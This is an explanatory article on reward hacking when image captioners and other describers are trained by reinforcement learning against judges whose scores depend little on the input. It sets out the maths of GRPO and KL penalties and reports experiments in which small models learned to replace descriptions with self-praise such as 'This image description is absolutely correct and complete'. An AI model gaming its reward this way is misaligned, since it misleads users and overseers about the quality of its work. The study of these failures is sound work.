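# Generic outputs in reinforcement learning when the reward for descriptions is ungrounded

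## What does it mean for a description's reward to be ungrounded?

In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to describe images using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and trains it to score higher. Under one of the rewards they compared, the models ended up praising the description instead of describing the image.

A generic output is a text that would suit almost any picture and says nothing specific about the one at hand. Generic outputs can appear whenever a model learns to describe something (an image, a document, the internal state of another model) and the score used to train it depends too little on the thing described. These descriptions matter because developers train vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, on millions of machine-written captions, and auditors have begun to read machine-written accounts of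 what is happening inside a language model.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps. First, the model receives an input, such as a photograph. Second, it samples a description by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text and drawing one, so a second run on the same photograph usually produces different words. Third, a scorer assigns the description a single number, the reward. Fourth, an update adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring descriptions more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward is the only feedback the update uses, and no step supplies the description the model should have written.

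The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. The scorer may be a simple formula or another model, called a judge. Some judges are general-purpose models prompted to give a score. Others are reward models, which developers train specifically for scoring, often on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one.

Recent captioning experiments mostly use an update rule called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples several outputs for the same input, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. Huang and colleagues sampled four captions per image. If a judge scores the four captions 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6, so the update makes the caption with 8 more probable and the caption with 4 less probable, and the two captions with 6 don't contribute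 to the update. A clipping rule limits how much any one batch can change the policy. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and compares each output's reward with that prediction. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), reports that replacing the second network with GRPO's group average roughly halves the memory and computation.

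GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same input, so it discards any part of the reward they all share. If a judge adds two marks to every caption of a sunset but none to captions of a car park, subtracting the group's mean score removes those two marks, and the policy trains exactly as it would have without them. Only score differences between captions of the same image affect training. A reward can therefore vary widely from image to image without encouraging the policy to use the image, unless the score gap between the same two captions also changes with the image.

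Many training runs add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which uses a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Giving the penalty more weight makes learning safer but slower. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes the penalty to keep training stable, whereas the training objective that Huang and colleagues print has no such term. The penalty does not directly depend on whether a caption is true, so a false caption that the reference model would readily have written incurs little penalty.

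### Dependence, not access

A reward is ungrounded when it depends little or not at all on whether the output fits its input. A reward can be ungrounded even if the judge has access to the input, and grounded even if the judge does not.

RubiCap, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, is designed so that the reward depends on the image even though the judge never receives it. Before training, a strong model examines each image and writes a list of pass-or-fail criteria for its caption. For a photograph of a cake, one criterion is that the caption reports the inscription, "24 CARROT CAKE". During training, a text-only model applies the criteria. A caption that ignores the cake still fails, because the criteria were written from the photograph.

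A judge can have access to an image without its verdict depending much on it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a question about an image and two candidate answers, and measured how often they picked the answer that people had preferred, both with and without the image. On one benchmark, removing the image lowered no judge's accuracy by as much as 3 percentage points, and two of the six judges did very slightly better without it. On the other benchmark, the largest loss was 4 points, and GPT-4o fell from 61.1% to 57.9%. The judges tended to prefer the answer with more explanation and detail, even when the detail was wrong. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park, which the image did not show. The judge chose the answer that invented a name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied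 that the image gave no name.

The small drops in accuracy may be weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, point out that in collections of answer pairs the visually correct answer is usually also the more fluent one, so a judge can reach the right verdict from the text whether or not it also uses the image. They define grounding as the effect of the image's content on the verdict while the text stays fixed, which is close to the definition above. To measure it, they insert one false visual claim into a piece of step-by-step reasoning about an image, then edit the image so that the claim becomes true. The score is how often the verdict changes after this edit, minus how often it changes when they re-encode the image without altering its content. A judge that is blind to the image scores 0 and a perfectly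 grounded one scores 1.

The groundedness scores of nine judges, averaged over four datasets (two of them very small), ranged from −0.01 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine. Groundedness is a matter of degree, and Khanbayov and Kurban found that it varied more between tasks than between judges. A judge can also score low even though it uses the images. On one dataset the Llama judge scored exactly 0, yet on the unedited images it marked down the reasoning with the false claim in all 22 cases. Its score was low because its verdicts didn't change to match the edits. Blanking out the image doesn't settle whether a judge is grounded either. The four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank but in only 57% when it was replaced with a wrong one, so they seem to have been reacting more to the presence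 of a picture than to its content.

### A scale of rewards

One can order the rewards in use by how much the input has to enter the score.

The least grounded rewards score only the text. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a length term that gives full marks to any caption of up to 2,048 tokens (the fragments in which language models process text), then falls steadily to zero at 3,072. For video captions, a further term checks that the timestamps are well formed and in chronological order. A caption copied from a different video would score just as well on both terms. This is harmless in *CapRL++* because the terms are added to a reward that does depend on the picture, but used alone they would be ungrounded by construction.

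In one of the baselines that Huang and colleagues tested, a vision-language judge gives each caption a single score from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and quality of writing. Judging accuracy and completeness requires the image, but judging the writing does not. Readers cannot tell from the score which of these qualities produced it, and how much the reward depends on the image is determined by how the judge weighs them.

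A reward can also depend on the input indirectly, by comparing the output with a reference answer, which is a known good description, perhaps written by a person. The formula ROUGE-L scores a caption by how much its wording overlaps with the reference. A caption of a different picture therefore generally scores lower, but so does an accurate caption that uses different words. A judge can make the comparison instead. The self-praising captioners trained this way, with a vision-language judge that had a reference caption in its prompt. So a reward's place on the scale describes how it was built, and how much it actually depends on the input has to be measured.

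More grounded rewards test what the text conveys. *CapWAP* (2020) rewarded captions that let a reader answer questions about the image. In a later version by Xing and colleagues, a language model without access to the image answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone, and the reward is its share of correct answers. If the question is about the colour of a frisbee, a caption that mentions a red frisbee gives the model the answer, while a stock caption leaves it to guess. To limit the reward from guessing, Xing and colleagues kept only questions that a vision-language model got right with the image and wrong without it. The reward depends only on what the questions cover, so an error elsewhere in the caption does not lower it.

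The most grounded rewards measure how well the input can be reconstructed from its description. *CycleCap* (2026) passes each caption to a text-to-image model and rewards the captioner according to how closely the new picture resembles the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a language model's activations, which are long lists of numbers that encode the model's internal state at one point in a text. One model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, a second turns the English back into numbers, and the reward rises as the two lists get closer. The paper scores reconstruction on a scale where 0 corresponds to always guessing the average activation and 1 to perfect recovery. Giving every activation the same description can score no higher than 0, because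 the second model would have to return the same numbers every time. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Generic, repetitive and false outputs

Three captioners might each write ten captions for each of a hundred photographs. The first praises itself in every caption, whatever the photograph shows. The second writes one accurate sentence per photograph and uses it for all ten captions. The third writes ten different captions per photograph, each describing the right sort of scene but including an object that is not there. People have used the word "collapse" loosely for both the first and second behaviors, and a carelessly chosen metric can fail to distinguish them.

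*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes input dependence from within-input diversity in the written reasoning of agents, models that act over several turns. The distinction also applies directly to captions. Input dependence is how much an output reveals about which input produced it (formally, mutual information). Within-input diversity is how much the outputs vary across repeated samples for the same input (formally, conditional entropy). A captioner that always gives each photograph its own accurate sentence has high input dependence and low within-input diversity, which may be acceptable. A captioner that gives every photograph the same sentence is low on both.

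The troublesome combination is high diversity with low input dependence, which Wang and colleagues call template collapse. The self-rewarding captioner shows it if the wording changes each time, so that ten captions for one photograph vary but none has anything to do with the photograph. Training teams commonly treat diversity as a sign that training is going well, so they flag the accurate but repetitive captioner and miss template collapse.

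Neither quantity measures confabulation, a specific claim that is false of the thing described. For example, given an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system produced the false claim that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular chronicle. This claim is not generic, since it plainly depends on the input. Over training, the system's descriptions became more informative while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

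*CCCaption* (2026) makes a related distinction for images. It scores completeness, the share of the image's facts that the caption covers, separately from correctness, the share of the caption's facts that the image supports. "A scene with several objects" is correct but leaves out almost everything in the image, while a long caption can cover most of the image but include a few invented objects. A reward that makes captions less vague may therefore do nothing to make them more accurate.

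### Ungrounded rewards as a case of reward hacking

Generic outputs under an ungrounded reward are an instance of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The general problem is older than the captioning experiments. Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing and robotic agents on human preferences in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to large language models in 2022. That same year, Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the imperfect reward lowers the true one. Work on over-optimization, the damage caused by optimizing a learned reward too hard, followed in 2023.

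The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward hacking usually develops. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality. Continued optimization then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features largely determine the score. The survey attributes this to compression. Any judge reduces a rich standard to one number, so some good and bad outputs receive the same score. An ungrounded judge is an extreme case, in which compression discards the input being described.

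This history is a reason to be cautious about audits of judges. Khanbayov and Kurban tested judges on fluent reasoning with one planted error, and Zou and colleagues tested them on ordinary answers to questions. Neither group used the verdicts it measured to train a policy. A judge might separate right from wrong among the captions a model writes early in training and still give top marks to a paragraph of self-praise, a kind of text it has rarely scored.

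An ungrounded reward drives training towards one stock text for all inputs only if that text outscores the competing accurate descriptions for nearly every input. If a judge gave every caption the same score, each score would equal its group's average, and the reward would not change the policy.

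## When does a generic description earn more than an accurate one?

Suppose a captioning model sees only two photographs, one of a brown dog on a beach and one of a red train at a platform, and describes each with one of three sentences. Two are accurate captions, one for each photograph. The third is a stock sentence, "A striking image, full of carefully observed detail." The judge gives 0.7 to the caption that matches the photograph, 0.5 to the caption of the other photograph and 0.8 to the stock sentence. Before training, the model writes these with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, respectively. These numbers are hypothetical.

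This judge scores the right caption 0.2 higher than the wrong one on both photographs, so an audit that used only pairs of right and wrong captions would find no errors. A model trained against it can still end up writing the stock sentence almost every time.

### Three parts of a reward

The reward for a text y on an input x can be written as a sum:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x, y)

Here a(x) is a bonus that every text earns on input x, b(y) is the average reward for text y across inputs, and m(x, y) is the remainder, which depends on how well the text fits the input. The split is unique if the bonuses average to zero over inputs and the fit terms average to zero both over the inputs for each text and over the texts for each input. In the example, a(x) is zero for both photographs because the three scores have the same total on each.

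| Text | Text alone, b(y) | Fit, m(x, y) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching caption | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| Other image's caption | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stock sentence | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, make a similar split for reward models that score answers to written prompts. They took pairs of answers from two datasets that one such model had been trained on, replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset, and recomputed the gap between the two answers' scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, which means that much of the model's preference came from the answers alone.

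The usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, allows a reward model to ignore the prompt. The loss falls whenever the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers widens. Since most pairs of answers appear with only one prompt, the model can widen these gaps using the answers alone. When Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the longer answer was preferred in 80% of pairs, the model's text-only preference for length grew much faster than its prompt-related preference.

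### What the group average removes

Subtracting the group average in GRPO cancels only a(x), the part of the reward that all captions of one image share, and leaves b(y) and m(x, y). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that this shared part also cancels in any other comparison between answers to one prompt. Replacing the average with another prompt-specific baseline, the general form given in *Le Critique* (2026), wouldn't remove a preference for one text over another either.

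The cancelled part can be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that, on one set of human-rated answers, differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation in scores from 18 automatic scorers, compared with 26% for the human ratings. Some of this variation came through the answers, because the scores still clustered by original prompt when one fixed instruction replaced every prompt.

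*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Scoring under the white prompt instead of the black one raised the reward by 0.331 for responses written to white prompts and by 0.153 for responses written to black prompts. The average increase, about 0.24, cancels out in GRPO because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. The rest is a bonus for content tailored to the prompt, which GRPO reinforces.

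In the captioning example, a group of four might contain three matching captions and one stock sentence, with an average score of 0.725. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the group's spread gives the stock sentence an adjusted score, or advantage, of +1.73 and each matching caption an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the three correct captions less probable because a higher-scoring stock sentence was in the same group.

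### The condition for failure

Write s for the stock text and y(x) for an accurate description of input x. A model that always writes s earns more than a model that always describes accurately when

average over x of r(x, s) > average over x of r(x, y(x))

The bonus a(x) is on both sides, so it cancels. The stock text therefore earns more when its advantage on text alone is larger than the accurate description's advantage on fit. In the example, the stock sentence scores 0.2 higher on text and 0.1 lower on fit, so it earns 0.1 more overall.

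The inequality compares always using the stock text with always describing the image accurately, but the best policy may mix the two. Suppose the stock text earned 0.8 on every image, while accurate captions earned 0.7 on nine images in ten and 0.95 on the tenth. Accurate captions would average only 0.725, but the model would earn the most by using the stock text on the nine and describing the tenth accurately.

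Averages are also misleading when a few scores are extreme. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one answer scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 1 on the other 99.9%. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better on almost every prompt. GRPO is less affected by extreme scores because it divides by the spread of scores in the group. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with groups of two, the higher-scoring output gets +1 and the lower −1, however small the gap. So under GRPO, how often a generic description outscores an accurate one can matter more than by how much.

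An obvious fix is to add a second reward that does depend on the image. Suppose an extra check gives w to the matching caption and nothing to the other two texts. The matching caption now earns 0.7 + w, so it beats the stock sentence only if w exceeds 0.1. A check that adds 0.05 would be fully grounded but wouldn't change which text earns the most. The check also has to distinguish the matching caption from the stock sentence. If it tested only for false statements about the scene, both texts would pass and gain the same amount, since neither makes any.

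### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the result because the stock sentence starts out rare. For a single input, the penalized objective is the expected reward minus β (beta, the weight of the penalty) times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Replacing r(y) with the equal quantity β log exp(r(y)/β) lets the two sums merge:

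J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all texts and doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so π* is the one best policy. It multiplies each text's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this optimum and interprets it as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that the maximizer is unique and notes that the same form is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which work on language models largely rediscovered. A smaller β makes the same score count as stronger evidence. In the example this gives:

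| β | Matching caption | Other image's caption | Stock sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.02 | 37.7% | under 0.1% | 62.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 99.6% |

The ratio of the stock sentence's probability to the matching caption's is (0.01/0.90) × exp(0.1/β). It reaches 1 when 0.1/β equals the natural logarithm of 90, about 4.5, so the crossover is at β ≈ 0.022. In general, the crossover β is the stock text's reward advantage divided by the logarithm of how many times likelier the accurate caption was at the start. Because of that logarithm, a low starting probability does little to stop the stock sentence from overtaking the caption. If the stock sentence had begun at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the crossover would fall only to about 0.007.

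The formula also shows that a grounded check can reduce the stock sentence's share even when it is too small to eliminate that sentence's lead in reward. A reward difference of 0.05 from the check halves the lead. At β = 0.01, this lowers the stock sentence's share from 99.6% to 62%, the same effect as doubling β.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. The reward, the reference model and the type and strength of the KL penalty together define training's target distribution, and a weak penalty tends to concentrate that distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

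The values of β in the table don't carry over to a GRPO run. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO leads to a different formula because it divides by the spread of the group's scores and its penalty acts as a different divergence. Changing both features would give the exponential form. Dividing every score by ten would lower the crossover in the example from 0.022 to 0.0022 but leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun also give 0.04 as the default penalty weight in TRL, a Hugging Face training library, and suggest that at such a value the reward may largely determine the result.

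### The policy cliff

Without any penalty, the best policy always outputs the top-scoring text. If the accurate caption's reward rose from 0.7 to 0.79, the best policy would still output only the stock sentence, but at 0.81 it would output only the accurate caption.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that such jumps are a general property of reward maximization. When two outputs tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one better, and a policy that always picks the best output then jumps to it. Xu uses this to explain failures such as ignoring formatting instructions when the reward counts only correct answers. The same sensitivity can be useful, since a small length penalty can select the shorter of two equally correct answers.

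Regularization makes the policy shift gradually, rather than abruptly, as rewards change. Xu proves this for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for randomness and is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a model that gives every output the same probability. The share of probability that can move is at most proportional to the change in reward divided by the weight of the bonus, so when the weight is small, a small change in reward can still cause a large shift. In the captioning example at β = 0.01, the stock sentence's share rises from 12% to 88% as its lead over the matching caption grows from 0.025 to 0.065. Rewording a judge's instructions could plausibly shift its scores by that much. If the two rewards are exactly equal, the exponential factors cancel and the matching caption keeps its starting advantage of 90 to 1.

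Xu also tested the idea on a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model trained with three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. Two runs used the same data and differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet the models scored quite differently on safety and values benchmarks. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the modification caused the difference, since, as Xu acknowledges, noise in training also makes runs diverge. The theorems describe only optimal policies, not how training approaches them.

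### Why training may find the stock text early

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that under idealized learning dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly over time. If the rate of change equals the difference between their rewards, training without a penalty for a time t multiplies each starting probability by exp(t × r), which gives exactly the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1/t. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL penalty that gets weaker the longer training runs.

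On this timescale, the matching caption's share first rises from 90% to about 96% near t = 10, because training suppresses the wrong caption before the stock sentence has become common. The share then falls, and the stock sentence overtakes the matching caption at t = 45. A team that measured accuracy only near the start would see only the improvement.

That calculation treats each photograph separately, but a real captioner uses the same parameters for all of them, so the stock sentence can take over sooner. With 1,000 images, groups of four captions per image and a starting probability of 0.01, the stock sentence appears in about 39 groups per pass through the data, and each of those groups reinforces it. A particular accurate caption gets reinforced only on its own image, once per pass. Shared parameters also help the model learn to describe images in general, so the stock sentence won't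 necessarily gain probability faster than accurate captions. But the model has to use the image to describe it accurately, and a stock sentence can become more probable for every image without the model doing so.

Once the model has collapsed, GRPO does little to change it. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) notes that a group whose scores are all equal contributes no gradient. When 99.6% of captions are stock sentences, a group of four contains nothing else 98% of the time. Switching to a better judge at that point would help only slowly, because the new judge would rarely receive an accurate caption to reward. A KL penalty would still pull the model back towards its starting point, and a team could restart from an earlier checkpoint.

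### Subtracting the reward on another image

The stock sentence earns as much on the wrong image as on the right one. One correction therefore scores each text a second time on a different image, x′, and subtracts:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − r(x′, y)

After the subtraction, the matching caption scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, the stock sentence scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the other image's caption falls to −0.2. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy now gives the matching caption a probability of 99.7%, and lowering β raises it further. With only two images, the subtraction doubles the fit term from 0.1 to 0.2. Averaging over many other images would leave it close to 0.1.

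The subtraction removes b(y) but brings back the bonus for the input, as a(x) − a(x′). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski derive the same shift for scores on swapped prompts. The group average in GRPO cancels this shift if every caption in the group uses the same second image, but the shift becomes noise if each caption gets its own random image. If a judge added 0.2 to every caption of a sunset, the noise would be as large as the matching caption's whole corrected reward.

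The choice of the second image also matters because the correction removes the reward for true details that both images share. If both photographs showed a brown dog on a beach, the accurate caption would earn 0.7 on each, so its corrected reward would be zero, the same as the stock sentence's.

Because the correction subtracts a caption's score on the second image, lowering that score increases the reward as much as raising the score on the first image by the same amount. A caption that scored 0.5 on its own image and 0.2 on the other would receive 0.3, more than the accurate caption's 0.2. An invented detail could produce this result if the judge accepted it for the beach image, where it was plausible, but penalized it for the railway platform image. The correction can therefore remove stock text but encourage invented details.

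It also assumes that text and fit contribute separately, which Mao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their own split. If polished prose instead doubled a caption's score, a polished matching caption would score 1.4 on its own image and 1.0 on the other. It would keep 0.4 after the correction, compared with 0.2 for a plain one, so the corrected reward would still favor polished prose. If the judge's score did not depend on fit at all, every corrected reward would be zero apart from random variation, which GRPO would magnify when it divided the rewards by their standard deviation.

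The score a text gets with the wrong input may not fairly measure what the text earns on its own. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) used reward models to pick the best of several solutions to mathematics problems. Removing the question hardly affected the choice, but pairing solutions with the wrong questions cut the average result to 24.0 in one comparison, below a baseline of 24.8. A mismatched input thus does more than withhold information, so subtracting its score can overstate how much a reward depends on the text fitting the input. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that the usual pairwise training doesn't determine how a reward model will score mismatched pairs.

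Mao and colleagues don't average raw scores across prompts, since the scores may be on different scales. For each pair of answers, they search for the text-only gap whose subtraction makes the two answers equally preferred on average over prompts. In the captioning example, the dog caption scores 0.1 below the stock sentence on the beach photograph and 0.3 below it on the train photograph. The text-only gap is −0.2, and subtracting it puts the dog caption 0.1 ahead on the beach photograph and 0.1 behind on the train photograph.

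Because the additive split may be inaccurate, they use the text-only gap to choose which examples a reward model should train on first, rather than using the remainder as a reward. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.72 to 0.82. RewardBench consists of ready-made pairs of answers, so it doesn't test texts that a policy has found by optimizing against the judge. The audits of judges described earlier have the same limitation.

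## What happened when image captioners were trained on a judge's overall score?

Huang and colleagues produced the self-praising captioners in an experiment that changed only the reward. They trained three Qwen vision-language models, with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters (2B, 3B and 7B), each for one pass over about 50,000 images from either PixMoCap or DenseFusion. The PixMoCap captions are people's spoken descriptions of the images, tidied up by a language model, while GPT-4V wrote those in DenseFusion.

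For two of the rewards, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B acted as the judge and gave each new caption an overall score from 0 to 10. The judge's prompt contained only the new caption in one version, while the other version added the collection's own caption of the image as a reference answer.

Once the captioners were trained, GPT-4.1 compared captions in pairs on 500 images held back from training. It was told to ignore style and length and to penalize invented objects heavily.

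### Self-praise in the smaller models

When the judge's prompt included the reference caption, the 2B and 3B models learned to write nearly the same caption for almost every test image. These captions contained a promise of a detailed description, followed by the claim that "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." After training on PixMoCap, the 3B model won only 7.8% of comparisons with its untrained version, and its win rate against the human captions fell from 34.0% to 4.0%. The score on an automatic measure of how many of the reference caption's objects, attributes and relations appear in the new caption fell from 56.9 to 13.3.

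This failure did not occur with the 7B model or when the judge had no reference. The table gives each trained model's win rate on PixMoCap against the same model before training, where 50% would mean no change.

| Reward | 7B | 3B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 59.6% | 54.0% | 52.2% |
| Judge's score, no reference | 66.2% | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Judge's score, with reference | 67.2% | 7.8% | 9.0% |
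| RubiCap's image-specific criteria | 70.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |

At 7B, training on the score with a reference also raised the win rate against human captions from 54.0% to 59.4%. Training on the score without a reference raised it to 61.0%.

Small differences in this table mean little. With 500 images, chance alone can shift a win rate by about four points either way, and the five results that Huang and colleagues report for their own 3B method in follow-up tests range from 66.4% to 69.0%. So the two judge-based rewards were about equally good at 7B. The 56-point gap at 3B is far too large to be test noise. An unlucky training run could explain one collapse, but that is less likely given that the 2B model collapsed too.

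The collapse also depended on the images or their reference captions. On DenseFusion, the 2B model trained with the reference won 42.2% of comparisons with the untrained model. But training with the judge and no reference gave a win rate of only 49.4%, and the measure of matching objects and attributes fell just slightly with the reference, from 59.8 to 58.3. Most of those captions must still have described their images. The run with the reference used the same model, judge and prompt as the PixMoCap run that collapsed, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

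Where the collapse happened, it damaged more than captioning. Huang and colleagues gave the 3B model nine tests of answering questions about images, and its average score fell from 77.6 to 47.3 after the PixMoCap run. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test with four options, it fell from 73.5 to 20.3, below the 25 expected from random guessing. On questions about scanned documents, it fell only from 92.6 to 85.4. Because the model could still read documents, it more likely stopped giving usable answers to some kinds of question than lost the ability to use images. Perhaps the habit of self-praise spread to those answers, but the paper includes none of them.

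### What the judge saw

It is unclear whether this judge saw the images. The printed prompts have a slot for the caption, and in one version a slot for the reference, but none for an image. The image may have been supplied separately, since the judge was asked whether the caption "correctly describe[s] what's in the image", and the prompts for the GPT-4.1 comparisons also lack an image slot even though they assume an image. If it was not, the judge without a reference scored text alone, and it would be surprising that this run produced better captions.

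The two prompts are nearly the same apart from the reference. Both list accuracy, completeness and writing quality, and describe the same bands of the 0 to 10 scale. The version with the reference adds an instruction to compare the two captions.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They say that holistic, unspecified judgments of quality, which they call a "vibe check", give models a shortcut to high rewards. Something about the comparison must also matter, because the judge without a reference was just as holistic and none of the runs trained with it shows a collapse in the win rates. One untested guess is that when a prompt contains two captions, the judge treats a sentence declaring "this image description" correct as a verdict on the comparison and follows it.

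Huang and colleagues also tested a reward that explicitly penalized self-evaluative language. They replaced the image-specific criteria with four that applied to every image: clear and fluent writing, no repetition or filler, no self-evaluative language, and coherence and informativeness. The 7B judge scored each criterion from 0 to 5, and for this test the paper states explicitly that the judge saw the image. The 3B model trained this way did not collapse, but it won only 55.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, while the model trained on the plain overall score won 64.0%. It won 32.8% of comparisons with human captions, slightly less than before training.

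The paper suggests that such criteria measure how well a caption reads rather than whether it mentions what is in this particular picture, so the judge has nothing definite to check even when it can see the picture. The result fits this explanation, since none of the four criteria mentions accuracy, whereas the plain score did. Banning self-praise removed one way to raise the score but gave the model little reason to describe the image better.

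### Two judges with opposite biases

Xing and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 as a baseline for their own question-answering reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on caption scores from two judges, each also with 3 billion parameters. One was UnifiedReward, a reward model trained to score images and text. The other was a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from before this training.

The prompts here are clearer about what the judges were given. Both describe the input as an image and a caption, and neither includes a reference. The judge has to score, from 1 to 5, how fully, closely and accurately the caption covers the image. The two prompts are nearly identical and differ mainly in the answer format.

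Under UnifiedReward, the captions got steadily shorter until the model wrote only ":description", which fits every image equally well. Under the Qwen judge, the captions grew long, but the added text had little to do with the image. The instructions were nearly identical, so the difference must have come mostly from each judge's own training.

One published example of the long style describes a bar chart from the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, on how many Republicans think Donald Trump fights for their beliefs. The caption makes ten numbered points, followed by two paragraphs about the caption itself, the second of which calls it "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". The caption's numbers are unreliable. It says younger groups had lower percentages than older ones, but gives 76% and 82% for the younger groups and 51% and 68% for the older ones. The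 chart's total for ages 50 to 64 is 92%.

The model trained on UnifiedReward described the same chart in one paragraph. It too ended with a sentence about how well the description had captured the findings. The starting model may already have written such sentences sometimes, which the judge's scores could then reinforce. Xing and colleagues don't report how often it did.

### Better captions despite the padding

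To measure how informative the captions were, Xing and colleagues gave them to a language model that could not see the images and had it answer questions from 11 benchmarks. The untrained captioner averaged 39.9. Training on UnifiedReward lowered the average to 38.4, while training on the Qwen judge raised it to 42.5. The average hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untrained | UnifiedReward as judge | Qwen as judge |
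|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 65.6 | 54.9 | 71.4 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 40.2 | 33.6 | 49.3 |
| SEED (general images) | 64.1 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 54.4 | 58.2 | 54.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 39.9 | 38.4 | 42.5 |

The second model improved even though it had learned to pad and praise its captions. Training on the Qwen judge's scores closed about half the gap between the 3B model and the untrained 7B model, which averaged 44.9. Roughly three quarters of the gain came from three benchmarks of charts and infographics, where images are full of numbers and labels and a longer caption has more to report. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was under one point.

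The test also penalizes padding only lightly, because a reader looking for one figure can skip two paragraphs of self-congratulation. A person who wanted a usable description would mind them more. The Qwen judge's scores evidently rose with both real detail and filler, and training produced both. Here the praise came after a description, whereas in Huang and colleagues' failed runs it replaced the description.

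The other model's average of 38.4 almost certainly comes from a version saved before the collapse was complete. If the captioner had written only ":description", a reader relying on its captions could hardly have answered 54.9% of questions about charts. Its output for the Pew chart is also a whole paragraph, not one word. Xing and colleagues don't state which stage of training they tested, but the final model would presumably have scored much lower. The mathematics result also inflates the average. WeMath scores rose under UnifiedReward as the captions lost content, so part of that benchmark seems to measure something other than what the caption conveys.

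Xing and colleagues suggest that UnifiedReward learned to give short captions higher scores because its training data included many captions from text-to-image datasets, which are typically short and name only the main objects. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture. They don't show, for example, that shortening an accurate caption raises its UnifiedReward score. They also report that the Qwen judge gives verbose captions higher scores, but they don't explain why.

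One small judge ruined the captions, and the other improved them on average but added a great deal of waste. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a vision-language model judge is "fundamentally unreliable" as a reward.

### Word overlap and image-text similarity

Rewards for image captioners caused problems well before developers used general-purpose models as judges. The standard reward measured word overlap with captions people wrote for the same image. CIDEr, a widely used formula, counts shared phrases and gives more weight to those that are rare across the whole collection of captions.

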